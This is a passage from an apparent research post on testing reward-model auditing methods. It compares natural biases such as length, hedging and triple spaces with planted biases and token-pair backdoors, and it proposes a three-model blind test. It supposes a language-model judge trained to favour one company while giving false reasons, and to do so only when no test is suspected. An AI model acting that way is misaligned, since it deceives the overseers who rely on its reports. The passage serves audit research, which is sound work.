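Setting this to 65.5% gives p ≈ 0.58, so adding the prefix to 58% of chosen responses and 42% of rejected ones would match the natural imbalance. The trained reward model might still learn a stronger or weaker preference, so the researcher would have to measure it. But the planted bias would at least start from realistic data.

The strongest reason to keep testing auditing methods on planted biases is that planted biases can be well hidden. A preference for long answers affects the score whenever two otherwise similar responses differ in length, so almost any sample of responses contains evidence of it. A backdoor is a hidden rule that takes effect only when some trigger is present. For example, a reward model might give a very high score to any response containing two particular tokens in a row. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion possible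 pairs, and an ordinary sample of responses may not contain the right one.

A search that improves its guesses step by step has the same difficulty. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy reached triple spaces through typos and repeated words, because wider gaps between words already raised the score. Half of a two-token trigger may have no effect, so the search would have no partial improvement to build on. Finding the length, hedging and triple-space biases in Skywork-Llama-8B is therefore weak evidence that an audit would find a backdoor in the same model.

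The gap is even wider for a language-model judge that explains its verdicts. Someone could train such a judge to favour one company's products and give other reasons for its choices, much as the models in *AuditBench* were trained not to admit their planted behaviours. The judge might also favour the company only when nothing in the prompt suggests a test. A natural length bias involves no false explanation and doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking, so finding one can't show that an audit would work on a deceptive model.

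Success at finding planted behaviours is also weak evidence that an audit would find natural biases. An audit can find a planted behaviour by having the model continue documents that describe it, or by detecting a trace of it on unrelated text, but neither method is obviously useful for finding a natural bias such as a preference for lists.

### Using both in one test

A developer could train three reward models from the same starting point. The first would use a set of preference data unchanged. The second would use a version of the data that slightly favours some invented attribute, such as mentioning a river, at a strength like the one calculated above. The third would contain a backdoor. The auditor would examine all three under neutral names, without knowing which was which.

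The unchanged model would show how often the auditor reports the planted attributes when they aren't there. All three models should also have similar natural biases, so the developer can use the natural answer key to check whether the planting changed anything else. If the hedging penalty were 27 points in the first model and 10 in the second, the change in the data probably affected more than rivers, and the second model would be a poor test.

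The invented attribute would also help to interpret the results for natural biases. An auditor that reports the hedging penalty may have guessed it from the literature, but hardly anyone would guess a preference for rivers. If the auditor finds the hedging penalty but misses an equally strong preference for rivers, it probably relied on prior knowledge. If it finds both, it can probably detect biases of that strength without having read about them.

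The developer should report the natural, planted and backdoor results separately. An auditor who finds 80% of the natural biases and none of the backdoors averages 40%, and so does one who finds 40% of each. The first auditor would be useful for improving an ordinary reward model, but a poor choice for checking one that someone may have tampered with.
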